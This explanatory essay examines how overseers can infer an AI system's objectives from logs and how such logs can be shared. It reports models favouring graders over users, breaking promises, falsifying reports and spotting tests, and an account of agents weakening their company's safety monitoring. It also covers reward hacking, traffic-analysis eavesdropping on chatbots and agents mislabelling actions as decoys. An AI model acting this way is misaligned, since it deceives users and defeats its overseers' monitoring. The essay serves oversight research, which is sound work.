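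AI companies can make the patterns harder to read by adding random padding to each piece of text, sending several pieces at once or mixing in fake packets. OpenAI and Microsoft introduced padding after McDonald and Bar Or reported the problem. In a test on GPT-4o mini, padding reduced the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9% on a measure that combines how many target conversations the attack finds and how often its alarms are right. Fake packets had a similar effect on that model but doubled or tripled the traffic. Sending at least five pieces at a time removed most of the risk for most of the models tested, but not for GPT-4o mini.

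McDonald and Bar Or think padding probably makes their own attack impractical for now. *NetEcho* (2025) is much less reassuring about the defences that companies already use. Its attack combines traffic patterns with a language model that repeatedly revises a reconstruction of the conversation, and the paper reports an average success rate of 95% at recovering both the user's messages and the chatbot's answers.

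## How well can an overseer infer an AI system's objective from its behaviour?

An overseer, such as a developer's safety team or a regulator, usually knows an agent's instructions, which the eavesdroppers in the previous section tried to guess. The overseer wants to find out whether the agent pursues what its developers intended or something else that training happened to reward.

### Reconstructing a language model's reward

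Developers often finish training a language model with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. A separate program, the reward model, learns from people's judgments to score the language model's answers. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. An auditor can try to reconstruct the scores by comparing what the language model writes before and after this training.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, tried this on seven language models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They trained each model to avoid toxic language and used an existing toxicity classifier as the reward, so they knew the true objective. The auditor received pairs of short continuations of the same prompt, one from the original model and one from the trained model. It then followed these steps:

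1. Turn each text into a list of numbers taken from the model's internal activations, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these numbers.
2. Start with a bell curve for each weight, centred on zero, to represent what the auditor believes about it.
3. Adjust the curves to fit the first batch of pairs. If the trained model's text has a reward d higher than the other text, the auditor expects it to win the comparison with probability 1/(1 + e^(−αd)), where α is a fixed number.
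4. Repeat with four more batches, starting each time from the curves of the previous round.

The auditor ends up with a range of plausible rewards rather than a single guess. The inferred reward correctly identified the trained model's text in 75% of pairs for a model with 1 billion parameters, and in 77% for the largest model. Even a perfect reconstruction would miss some pairs, because the original models wrote toxic text only 12% to 26% of the time on high-risk prompts, and so in many pairs neither text is toxic. When Bou and colleagues used a reward for helpfulness instead, the inferred reward identified the trained model's text in about 73% of pairs.

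They present the narrowing of the curves as evidence that the objective becomes less ambiguous. By their measure, five rounds produced much narrower curves than one, but accuracy was slightly lower, at 75.2% after five rounds and 76.0% after one. If the 1-billion-parameter model has one weight for each of its 2,048 internal values, the typical margin of error per weight was about 16% smaller after five rounds than after one. Bayes' rule gives the same answer whether evidence arrives in one batch or five, so if both runs used the same pairs, the extra narrowing came from the approximation, not the evidence.

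Retraining the original model on the inferred reward was a more demanding test. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to write nonsensical but non-toxic fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, its text stayed fluent and its toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward.

The range of plausible rewards can also show when the auditor's inference may be unreliable. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts. Given one random text from an altered prompt and one from an unaltered prompt, the auditor was less certain about the first 86% to 88% of the time. A toxicity classifier did little better than chance, but there is no reason to expect it to detect irrelevant words. The auditor's uncertainty also had a correlation of 0.989 with a text's distance from the training texts, so a simple check for unusual text might have worked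 as well.

### Learning from the hard cases

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) also tried giving extra weight to the pairs an inferred reward gets wrong or scores almost equally. They tested this on four models with 135 to 410 million parameters, again with a known toxicity reward. On 10,000 online comments, their method classified 82.5% correctly, compared with 77.0% for standard inference. When they retrained one of the models, 6% of its output was toxic with their inferred reward, 9% with the standard one and 4% with the true reward.

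Sorting texts better doesn't necessarily mean recovering the objective better. The version that worked without toxicity labels scored 0.82 on distance from the true reward (0 is a perfect match and 2 is the worst possible), while standard inference scored 0.71. The paper describes the version without labels as the closest to the true reward, but its own scores contradict this. A version that used toxicity labels to find the failures scored 0.63, but an auditor who doesn't know the objective has no such labels.

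Patel and colleagues also prove that requiring a wider margin on the failures rules out some rewards. This shows less about ambiguity than it seems to, because when a reward is a weighted sum, multiplying every weight by the same large enough number satisfies any wider margin without changing how the reward ranks texts.

### Looking for reward hacking

A model engages in *reward hacking* when it earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward, for example by padding its answers because the reward model favours length. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, look for this in the reconstructed reward. They assume that training maximises the reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for departing from the original model. An answer's reward is then

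β × ln(probability after training / probability before training),

plus a number that is the same for all answers to that prompt. Suppose training makes a long answer three times as likely as before and a short one half as likely. The long answer's reward must be higher by β × ln(3/0.5), or about 1.8β.

The auditor can infer the reward without calculating these probabilities. It trains a neural network to pick out the trained model's answer when it is mixed with four answers from the original model, then uses the network's learned scores as the inferred reward.

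Beigi and colleagues tested how well a model's reward can be inferred from its behaviour, using Llama-2-7B and five known reward models. The inferred and true rewards ranked pairs of answers the same way 84% to 88% of the time. They then retrained the original model on each inferred reward. GPT-4 rated the retrained model's answers above those of the model trained on the true reward 46% to 49% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the answers were indistinguishable.

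One way to detect reward hacking is to split the inferred reward into many small components and check which ones contribute unusually much to known examples of hacked answers. In a model that had learned to write long answers, 22 components stood out, which responded to features such as repetition, needless caveats and padded lists. Given a random pair of one hacked and one normal answer, these components scored the hacked one higher 86% to 91% of the time. The figure was 68% to 72% for the reward model's own score and 58% to 79% for simple rules such as counting words.

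Retraining with a penalty on such components cut one model's refusal rate on harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, and the model still refused about as many harmful ones. But the auditor first needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so it can find more cases of a known problem but probably not a kind of hacking that nobody has thought of.

All three methods also need the model from before training. They infer only what training changed, so they miss any goal the original model already had. Since the researchers chose the true objectives themselves, nobody has shown how well these methods work when the objective is unknown.

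### Choosing from a list of goals

An overseer may only need to know which of several suspected goals an agent is pursuing. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested this on planning puzzles such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. The puzzles averaged about 14 candidate goals each, including the true one.

A classical method works out which steps every plan for a given goal must include, then picks the goal for which the log contains the largest share of those steps. Its answer included the true goal 45% of the time when 10% of the agent's actions were visible, and 99% of the time when all of them were.

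The researchers also gave the logs to language models. GPT-5.4's answers included the true goal 47% of the time with 10% of the actions and 79% with all of them. The 47% overstates how well it identified the goal, because it named 4.6 goals on average, compared with 1.3 for the classical method. GPT-4o scored 44% with 10% of the actions and 45% with all of them, and did worse in between, apparently because it relied on prior assumptions about which goals were likely. An overseer who uses a language model to read logs should therefore check that the model's answers change with the evidence.

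### When an error looks like a goal

Every action in those puzzle logs was part of a plan that reached the goal, but a language model agent's actions are not always part of such a plan. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, in a grid of 81 squares where it had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. On each turn, the model saw the whole map, reasoned in writing and then moved left, right, up or down. The researchers recorded 200 runs with 3,194 decisions.

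They then inferred how much the model valued each situation it could move into, assuming that it chose each move with a probability proportional to e^(value of the resulting situation). In situations they had not used for the fit, the inferred values predicted 45.2% of the model's moves. Guessing at random would get 25% right, and always naming the model's most common move would get more. When the researchers made the model move without reasoning first, the figure was 29.2%. They calculated the values from the model's internal activations, which an action log does not contain.

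A control experiment on a four-room map suggests that much of the method's inaccuracy came from the agent's behaviour. When the researchers replaced the agent's moves with the best possible moves and changed nothing else, accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0%. The method can therefore recover an objective from an agent that pursues it well. The values inferred from the agent's own moves favoured a best move only 36.9% of the time. An overseer who trusted these values would conclude that the agent was often not trying to reach the goal square.

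Such a mistake can arise when an agent walks into a wall, which leaves it where it is. In three decisions that Okcu and colleagues examined closely, the model moved into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked.

Suppose an agent next to the key walks into a wall three times and takes the key once. According to the formula, it values staying put ln 3 (about 1.1) more than getting the key. But it may have wanted the key all along and made three mistakes. In that case, it would mislead even an observer who knew exactly what it believed, unlike the person in Steinhardt and Evans's café example, who misled observers because of a false belief.

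The model's moves may often reflect a passing line of reasoning rather than a stable preference. Okcu and colleagues took the beginning of the model's reasoning about one decision and attached it to the prompt for a second decision, where the model had made a different move. The model then gave an average probability of 60% to 67% to the move it had made in the first decision, and 13% to 17% to its original move in the second.

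An overseer with access to a model's internal activations can sometimes read its next step directly. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) studied a coding model as it wrote programs that consisted of several tasks. The researchers used 122 of the model's internal components to describe the task it was about to start. The description matched what the model went on to write in about 90% of cases when it was produced three tokens (words or parts of words) before the task began. However, the prompt had listed the tasks, and the description covers only the model's next task, not its reason for doing it.

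### Experiments that separate goals

Some different goals produce the same behaviour in every ordinary log. For example, during reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's output. A model that tries to do what its users want and a model that tries to get a high score behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want. To tell them apart, an overseer has to create a situation where the two goals conflict.

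Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models follow a grader's preferences or users' preferences by changing what the models believed about each. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts about a world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader rewards double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. They trained another copy on documents that described the reverse. Both copies then wrote code without any reminder of these preferences. If the first copy uses double quotation marks and the second uses single ones, the model is following the grader's preferences over the users'.

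The documents have to describe two parties whose preferences conflict. In early trials, Højmark and colleagues described only one party's preferences, and the models assumed that other parties shared them. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would also work less well, because the model might not believe it, or might recognise a test and do what it thinks the testers want to see.

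To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. Højmark and colleagues think its training was incomplete, which is plausible because the original model leaned towards the grader. But the result would be the same if the method slightly overestimated loyalty to the grader, so small differences should be interpreted with caution.

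The method also detected a known change in behaviour. In a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests through further training, beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 in the unmodified model.

Højmark and colleagues then examined four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership, changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two.

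Another experiment tested a conflict between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then needed that tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Documents say the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
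| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the documents roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early stage and multiplied them by about 68 at the late stage. A similar difference appeared in a test where the model could falsify reports. An overseer who saw only the late model's behaviour in the last column would find that it kept its promise 91% of the time and might well call it honest.

These results cover coding tasks and honesty tests, and versions of o3 from before any safety training. The method also can't show whether a model seeks high scores for their own sake or to protect some other aim, for instance by giving its developers no reason to modify it.

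### Auditing prices for regret

Regulators can sometimes assess possible price-fixing without inferring a pricing algorithm's objective. In simulations, pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices high without communicating, although each was designed only to maximise its own profit. A colluding seller and a competing seller can therefore have the same objective. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes testing whether a seller's prices were good responses to the market, including to its rivals' prices.

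In their main example, converted to dollars, one seller's cost is $10 per item and the other's is $20. Each visitor values each seller's item at a random amount between $0 and $100 and buys at most one item. The profits in the table follow from these assumptions.

| | Seller 1 | Seller 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive price | $50 | $55 |
| Profit per visitor | $15.95 | $11.42 |
| Colluding price | $60 | $66 |
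| Profit per visitor | $17.11 | $12.04 |
| Best response to the other's colluding price | $52 | $56 |
| Profit per visitor | $17.73 | $12.96 |

Both sellers earn more by colluding than by competing, but either could earn even more by undercutting the other. If Seller 1 keeps charging $60, it gives up 62 cents per visitor. The audit measures these forgone earnings, called regret. A seller whose regret shrinks towards zero is responding to the market, which the researchers count as evidence that it is not colluding.

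Nekipelov and colleagues inferred advertisers' values from low regret in auctions, comparing each advertiser's bids with a single fixed bid. Hartline and colleagues use the stricter *calibrated regret*, which measures, for each price in the log, how much more the seller would have earned by charging some other price every time it charged that one.

Suppose Seller 1 can recognise visitors who value both items at $50 or less. It charges them $30 and everyone else $66, the same as Seller 2. It earns $17.80 per visitor, and no single price would earn more than $17.73, so it passes the weaker test. But it would earn $19.11 if it replaced only the $66 price with $60, and calibrated regret reveals this.

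The weaker test can fail even if no seller has private information. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) gives an example in which one seller manipulates the other's learning algorithm into charging high prices much of the time. Both sellers earn more than they would under competition, and neither could have earned noticeably more by charging a single fixed price.

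### What the regulator's log must contain

To carry out this audit, the regulator needs the price charged in each round, the quantity sold and the probability that the algorithm gave to each possible price. A rival who records only a shop's prices doesn't have enough data to do the same.

The probabilities help the regulator estimate what other prices would have earned. If an algorithm charges $52 in 2% of rounds, the regulator counts each sale at that price 50 times. The estimate is then right on average, though it can be far off if the algorithm rarely charges $52.

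The original test works only if the algorithm gives every price some chance of being chosen in every round, which forces sellers to explore. The 2025 version drops this requirement. For prices the seller never tries, it uses the sales figures that would make the seller's regret highest without contradicting the data. In the researchers' model, a higher price never attracts more buyers, so the number of sales at $50 limits the possible number at $52. If the regulator doesn't have the algorithm's probabilities for choosing each price, it can estimate them from how often each price appears over a short period, provided the algorithm learns slowly.

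The regulator may not know the seller's costs either. A seller passes if its regret is low for any cost that the regulator considers plausible, so it can pass by acting as though its costs were higher than they are. In the example, $60 and $66 would be the best responses for sellers with costs of about $26 and $38. Hartline and colleagues (2025) found the same loophole in simulations, where colluding algorithms failed the audit if the regulator knew their costs well but passed if it allowed a wide range of costs. The regulator therefore has to investigate which costs are reasonable in the industry.

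Failing the audit doesn't prove collusion, because a seller that is bad at setting prices also has high regret. Hartline and his co-authors think the law could still require sellers to pass, since sellers can choose from known algorithms that pass. The audit's result applies only to the period in the log, not to everything the algorithm might do.

### Untested situations and unexplained motives

A developer can test a system on simulated inputs, but these may differ from the inputs it receives in use. Hartline and colleagues mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran more cleanly during official tests than on the road. Logs from real use avoid this problem, but they cover only situations that have already come up. For instance, an audit of a model's toxic language can't show what the model would do if it found a company's passwords.

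Language models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. When Højmark and colleagues put a conflict between the grader and users in the prompt, one model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. Its choice looked like loyalty to users, but its reasoning suggested that it was trying to please the graders. GPT-5.5 also treated the conflict as a test and wrote its code the way users preferred. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

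A model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal that it is aware of being graded. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled, Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations showed signs of this awareness, even when neither the prompt nor the model's own text mentioned grading.

In October 2026, OpenAI described cases in which its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. It knew what the agents had done but had no satisfying explanation of why. An agent that tries too hard to finish its task could leave the same log as one that wants to avoid oversight. One way to tell them apart would be to give the agent tasks that monitoring doesn't obstruct. An agent that only wanted to finish would have no reason to interfere with the monitoring, so if the agent still interfered, trying too hard to finish would become a much less likely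 explanation. If it left the monitoring alone, it might still want to avoid oversight but have recognised the test.

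## Can logs be useful to overseers without helping adversaries?

The audits in the previous section require detailed records of what a system did. A competitor with a copy of those records could run the same analysis, so companies have a reason to withhold the records from everyone, including regulators. The strength of that reason depends on what an adversary could do after inferring the system's objective.

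### What an adversary can gain

The simplest harm is that a rival can copy what the agent learned. The shop in the first section gave up $960 in revenue while finding out that $6 was the best price for its app. A rival with similar customers could read that price in the shop's log and charge $6 from the start, without losing any revenue to experiments. If every shop expects rivals to copy it, each does best to wait for another to experiment, and the experiments may never happen.

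A seller can do more than copy if its customer is a learning program. In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2017), Braverman, Mao and colleagues studied buyers that use *mean-based* algorithms, which rarely choose an option that has so far earned much less in total than the best one. Many standard bandit algorithms are mean-based.

Here is one of their examples with larger numbers. An advertiser's program can buy 12,000 clicks from a search engine, one at a time. Half the clicks are worth $1 to the advertiser, a quarter are worth $2 and a quarter are worth $4. The program knows the value of each click, but the search engine doesn't. The program has to decide whether to buy each click before it learns the price. With a fixed price, the most the search engine can earn is $12,000, by charging $1, $2 or $4 per click.

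Instead, the search engine gives away the first 6,000 clicks and charges $4 for each click after that. The program keeps buying each kind of click until its losses on that kind equal its earlier gains.

| Value of click | Gain from free clicks | Result per click at $4 | Program buys until | Search engine receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $3,000 | −$3 | click 8,000 | $4,000 |
| $2 | $3,000 | −$2 | the end | $6,000 |
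| $4 | $6,000 | $0 | the end | $6,000 |

The search engine earns $16,000, a third more than it would at the best fixed price. Yet the program has no regret in the usual sense, because for each kind of click it did at least as well as it would have done by always buying or never buying. With a more elaborate schedule of free and overpriced clicks, the search engine could earn close to $24,000, the full value of the clicks.

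Braverman and colleagues call such an auction unnatural because it works only if the program will bid more than a click is worth. But even if the program never overbids, the search engine can earn $14,000 by lowering its minimum bid from $2 to $1 after the first third of the clicks. In *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023), Cai, Weinberg and colleagues designed an auction that extracts the full value from several mean-based buyers at once, even if the seller doesn't know exactly which algorithm they use.

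These sellers exploit how a buyer learns and hardly need to know its objective. The schedule that earns almost $24,000 works for any mix of click values.

Other kinds of exploitation do depend on the objective. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) considered a player who repeatedly plays a game against a low-regret learner and knows the learner's payoffs. Under mild assumptions, this player can earn about as much per round as it could by announcing a strategy in advance and letting the learner choose its best reply. Against a mean-based learner, it can sometimes earn more. In one of their games, announcing a strategy earns the player at most 0 per round on average, but playing one action for the first half of the game and another for the second half earns about 1.

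*Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) studies a player who doesn't know the learner's payoffs. If the player knows only that the learner has low regret, no method reliably reaches the announced-strategy benchmark. The paper describes two games and shows that, for any method, some low-regret learner makes the player fall well short of the benchmark in at least one of them. But for two kinds of learner whose update rule is partly known, the player can infer the payoffs from how the learner's probabilities change. This takes only a small share of the rounds, and the player can exploit the learner in the rest.

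This is the best evidence that a readable objective can be dangerous, since the adversary first infers the objective from behaviour and then profits from it. Finding the most profitable strategy may take an impractical amount of computing, and *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) reports a proof that this kind of problem is computationally hard. But the advertiser is still vulnerable, because the adversary can give clicks away and then raise the price without any computing.

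Traders can profit from working out someone's objective even if that person isn't learning anything. A pension fund that wants to buy 100,000 shares usually splits the order into small pieces so that other traders don't notice. If it buys 1,000 shares every four minutes, a trader who has seen ten of these purchases may guess that more will follow, buy some shares first and sell them to the fund later. If this raises the price of the remaining 90,000 shares by 10 cents each, the fund pays $9,000 more. The trader could do this with a list of trades that doesn't name the buyer.

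### What an overseer can gain

The case for readable objectives starts with the fact that people can't correct a harm they can't see. Instacart ended its price tests 13 days after Groundwork Collaborative published shoppers' screenshots. If the company had been able to hide the pattern, shoppers wouldn't have known there was anything to object to.

AI agents make this problem larger because they act for many people on many websites, often without anyone watching. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan, Ezell and colleagues propose three measures. An identifier would show a website or another agent that it is dealing with an AI agent, and which one. Real-time monitoring would flag problems while someone can still stop them. Activity logs would let investigators work out afterwards what happened. The paper also discusses how these measures could affect privacy and concentrate power.

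The identifier matters because an overseer has to find an agent before reading its log. *Detecting Shadow AI* argues that every agent has a "behavioural twin", an ordinary program that starts the same processes and opens the same kinds of connection. In the paper's small tests on a single computer, two detection rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin as an agent. A detector that also checked which AI services a program contacted flagged none of the twins and found each of the 12 test agents in most runs. But when an agent ran only occasionally, the detector found it in about one scan in three.

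Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, as published in 2024, requires *high-risk* AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and check how it operates. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the organisations that use it to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Under Article 21, a regulator can access the provider's logs by making a reasoned request.

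None of these logging duties applies yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. By October 2026, only one of the standards, on quality management, had been published, so companies don't yet have an official standard for what a sufficient log contains.

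The duties may also fail to preserve the most informative entries, which come from an agent's early exploration. If a company deletes entries after six months, an auditor who arrives a year after launch may see only the behavior the agent settled on. The Act doesn't specifically require a system to record the probability of each action, which the audit for price-fixing uses. An ordinary shop's pricing program is not on the high-risk list, so the shop with the app wouldn't have to keep a log.

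### Where the two cases conflict

Much of the argument for secrecy concerns rivals and trading partners, while much of the argument for visibility concerns regulators and a system's own users. Both arguments can be right if these observers are different people, but sometimes the same people belong to both groups. Instacart's shoppers, for example, were checking the company's conduct, but as customers they could also have used what they learned to wait for a lower price.

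Rivals and regulators also often want different information. A rival wants the price the shop found, $6, while a regulator wants to know the shop's purpose, such as whether it is competing for customers or helping to keep prices high. A company can announce its purpose without revealing that price, but a regulator who wants to check the announcement has to compare it with the shop's prices, including the $6.

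Knowing an agent's goal doesn't always let others exploit the agent. In a constant-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, each player already knows what the other wants. Deng and colleagues proved that even a player with full knowledge can't push a low-regret learner's average payoff below what the learner could have guaranteed itself. The other player's earnings are limited in the same way in any game where the learner has only two actions and its payoffs don't depend on private information.

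The advertiser can also protect itself by using a better learning algorithm. Its program had stopped buying $1 clicks by click 8,000 but kept buying $2 clicks at a loss after that. If it had stopped buying both at the same point, it would have kept $2,000 of its gains on the $2 clicks. Braverman and colleagues describe an algorithm that in this way compares its behavior on each kind of click with its behavior on less valuable ones. A seller can't earn noticeably more from a buyer using this algorithm than by charging the best fixed price, even if the seller knows the algorithm and the mix of values. Deng and colleagues found that learners with low *swap regret*, which is closely related to the calibrated regret in the price-fixing audit, have similar protection in general games.

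This defence doesn't require hiding anything, so an auditor can still read the log. It protects against a seller who manipulates prices over time, but not against a rival who copies the answer or a trader who buys ahead of a large order.

Schemes like this don't always leave the buyer worse off, either. In the example, the advertiser still gains $6,000. It would have made $12,000 if the search engine had charged $1 throughout and nothing if it had charged $4, and the search engine would have earned the same either way. Braverman and colleagues leave open whether a buyer could ever benefit from being easy to exploit.

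### Decoys mislead auditors too

Hiding an objective in the actions themselves is different, because everyone who sees only those actions is equally misled.

An auditor wants to know which of two goals an agent has. With goal A, the agent picks the left of two options two times in three, and with goal B one time in three. If both goals seemed equally likely at first, the auditor needs about 20 actions on average before one looks 100 times as likely as the other. If four in five actions are decoys that the agent chooses by tossing a coin, that number rises to about 520 for both the auditor and a rival.

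Buyers can make a sales log misleading by refusing prices below what the product is worth to them. Suppose a product is worth $8 to a buyer and the seller asks $6. If the buyer expects one refusal to lower the price to $4 for good, the buyer gains by refusing as long as a dollar in the next round is worth more than 50 cents today. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2013) proves that a seller can learn the right price from such buyers only if they care little enough about the future. A regulator who used the same refusals to estimate what the product was worth to buyers would also get it wrong.

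Financial law already forbids one kind of decoy. In US futures markets, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bans *spoofing*, or placing an order while intending to cancel it before anyone can accept it. A fund that used fake sell orders to disguise its purchases would break this rule even if it only wanted to protect itself from other traders.

The auditor can learn more from the logs than the rival can if it gets information the rival doesn't. The firm that surveyed customers about decoy prices could give the auditor its search program, the customers' answers and the random numbers it used. The auditor could then rerun the search and see which questions were decoys. In the example with two goals, an auditor who knew which actions were decoys would need only about 100 log entries, 20 of them real.

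This works only if the agent labels its actions honestly. An agent that decides for itself which actions to call decoys can use the label to excuse anything it shouldn't have done. For example, a research agent that looks up how to break into a company's network can label the search as camouflage. Recording each label before the action prevents the agent from changing it later, but the agent can still lie when it writes the label.

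It is safer to keep decoy requests out of the agent's control. A separate program could send them over the same internet connection while the agent does only the real job. The internet provider would see a mixture of real and decoy requests, but the auditor could read the agent's own log, which would contain no decoys.

That isn't possible when the decoy has to be a real action. Rangers who visit an empty part of the park to mislead poachers do spend the evening there. An auditor could ask them for their true objective and planning method, then check whether these produce the observed patrols. But the patrols would also fit other objectives, so the auditor would still be relying partly on the rangers' word.

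### Letting overseers see more than rivals

Companies can avoid decoys by controlling who sees the log, most directly by showing the full log only to an overseer who promises to keep it confidential. The AI Act takes this approach, and its article on confidentiality has applied since August 2025. The overseer gets unaltered evidence, but everyone else has to trust the overseer's conclusions. A regulator that holds many companies' logs also becomes an attractive target for hackers.

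Publishing a log after a few months, rather than at once, does less harm to its owner if the secrets in it expire. The firm's test prices are worth little to a rival after the launch, and knowing the fund's purchases is worth little to traders once it owns all 100,000 shares. The fund would still reveal how it usually splits its orders, which could help traders recognise the next one. Delay also makes the log useless for stopping harm in progress. If shoppers had seen Instacart's prices only a year later, they would have kept paying them until then.

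Publishing totals instead of individual entries gives limited protection. The shop's three customer totals show which price won, and a rival who knows the shop's algorithm can also compare the gaps. As with the hospital's medicines, noise that hides one customer doesn't hide the winner. Hiding the winner would take noise on the scale of thousands of customers, which would also make the totals useless to an auditor.

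Combining many shops' logs hides each shop's best price much better. For example, a regulator could publish how many shops in a city charge different customers different prices without revealing any one shop's experiments. But nobody could use that figure to check a particular shop.

An overseer can also publish a verdict instead of data, such as whether a shop passed the audit for price-fixing. A single verdict reveals little, but a long series can reveal a great deal if someone chooses the questions. Twenty answers to yes-or-no questions like "Is the best price at least $5,000?" would determine the firm's price for its machine to within about a cent. A company that lets outsiders question its log therefore has to limit the number and kind of questions, even if nobody sees an entry.

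### Hardware and proofs

Secure hardware could make some of this trust unnecessary. The company would load its log into a protected part of a processor, where an agreed audit program would read the log and release only the verdict. *AViD Workshop 2026* explains that some modern processors and AI chips offer *remote attestation*, a way to prove to someone elsewhere which software they are running. The auditor would know that the agreed program had run, without seeing the log.

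The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, the security guarantee for Nvidia's H100 chip doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks or attempts to make the service unavailable. The first exception matters because a company being audited usually has physical access to its own chips.

Cryptographic proofs don't depend on trusted hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes one such proof system, FlashProve. A company first commits to a particular model without publishing it, and can then prove that a given answer came from that model and not from a cheaper or altered one. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could eventually help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

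They are still expensive. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) put the best existing methods of this kind at thousands of times slower than running the model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives FlashProve's overhead as 70 to 95 times. At that rate, proving an answer that costs a cent to produce would cost roughly 70 to 95 cents.

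An auditor wouldn't need a proof for every answer. If a company used the wrong model for 5% of its answers, an auditor who demanded proofs for 100 random answers would catch it 99.4% of the time. The proofs would take about as much computing as 9,500 ordinary answers, or roughly 1% of the total for a service that gives a million. This works only if the company doesn't know in advance which answers the auditor will choose.

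A proof of this kind shows which model acted, but not what it was trying to achieve. An overseer can mainly use the proof to confirm that the model in the log is the one they tested.

The shop could in principle use the same mathematics to keep its log private and publish a proof that the log passes a particular test for regret. Checking regret takes far less arithmetic than running a language model, so the overhead of the proof should matter less. No one seems to have built this for price audits, and the mathematics can't establish that the log is genuine, so a shop could prove that an invented log passes.

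To make it harder to invent entries, the shop could publish a *hash* of its log every evening. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and in practice it reveals nothing about a long and unpredictable log. The shop could then not rewrite old entries to suit an auditor. Customers' receipts could expose entries that were false from the beginning, if the auditor collected the receipts itself.

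### METR's access to Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how restricted access works in practice. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The evidence concerned a company's progress rather than an agent's goals, but a company could share action logs under the same arrangement.

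According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee survey results. The team also interviewed about 15 employees. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Readers can't fully check why METR settled on two, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic described these cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

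Anthropic paid for the research, and a competitor who saw the evidence might learn what had worked without paying for it. Outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions were needed to prevent this, because they can't see what was removed.

The two organisations had agreed on a partial remedy. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on the missing material. METR also published a table describing the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some cuts were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. For METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic had shared drafts of its report with and without redactions, so METR could see exactly what the public version left out.

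In 2026, access to the private version of an Anthropic risk report also changed what METR could tell the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version, in August, said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of the main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

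The difference mattered because readers had begun watching for a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone with only the public report would have had much less reason to suspect this.

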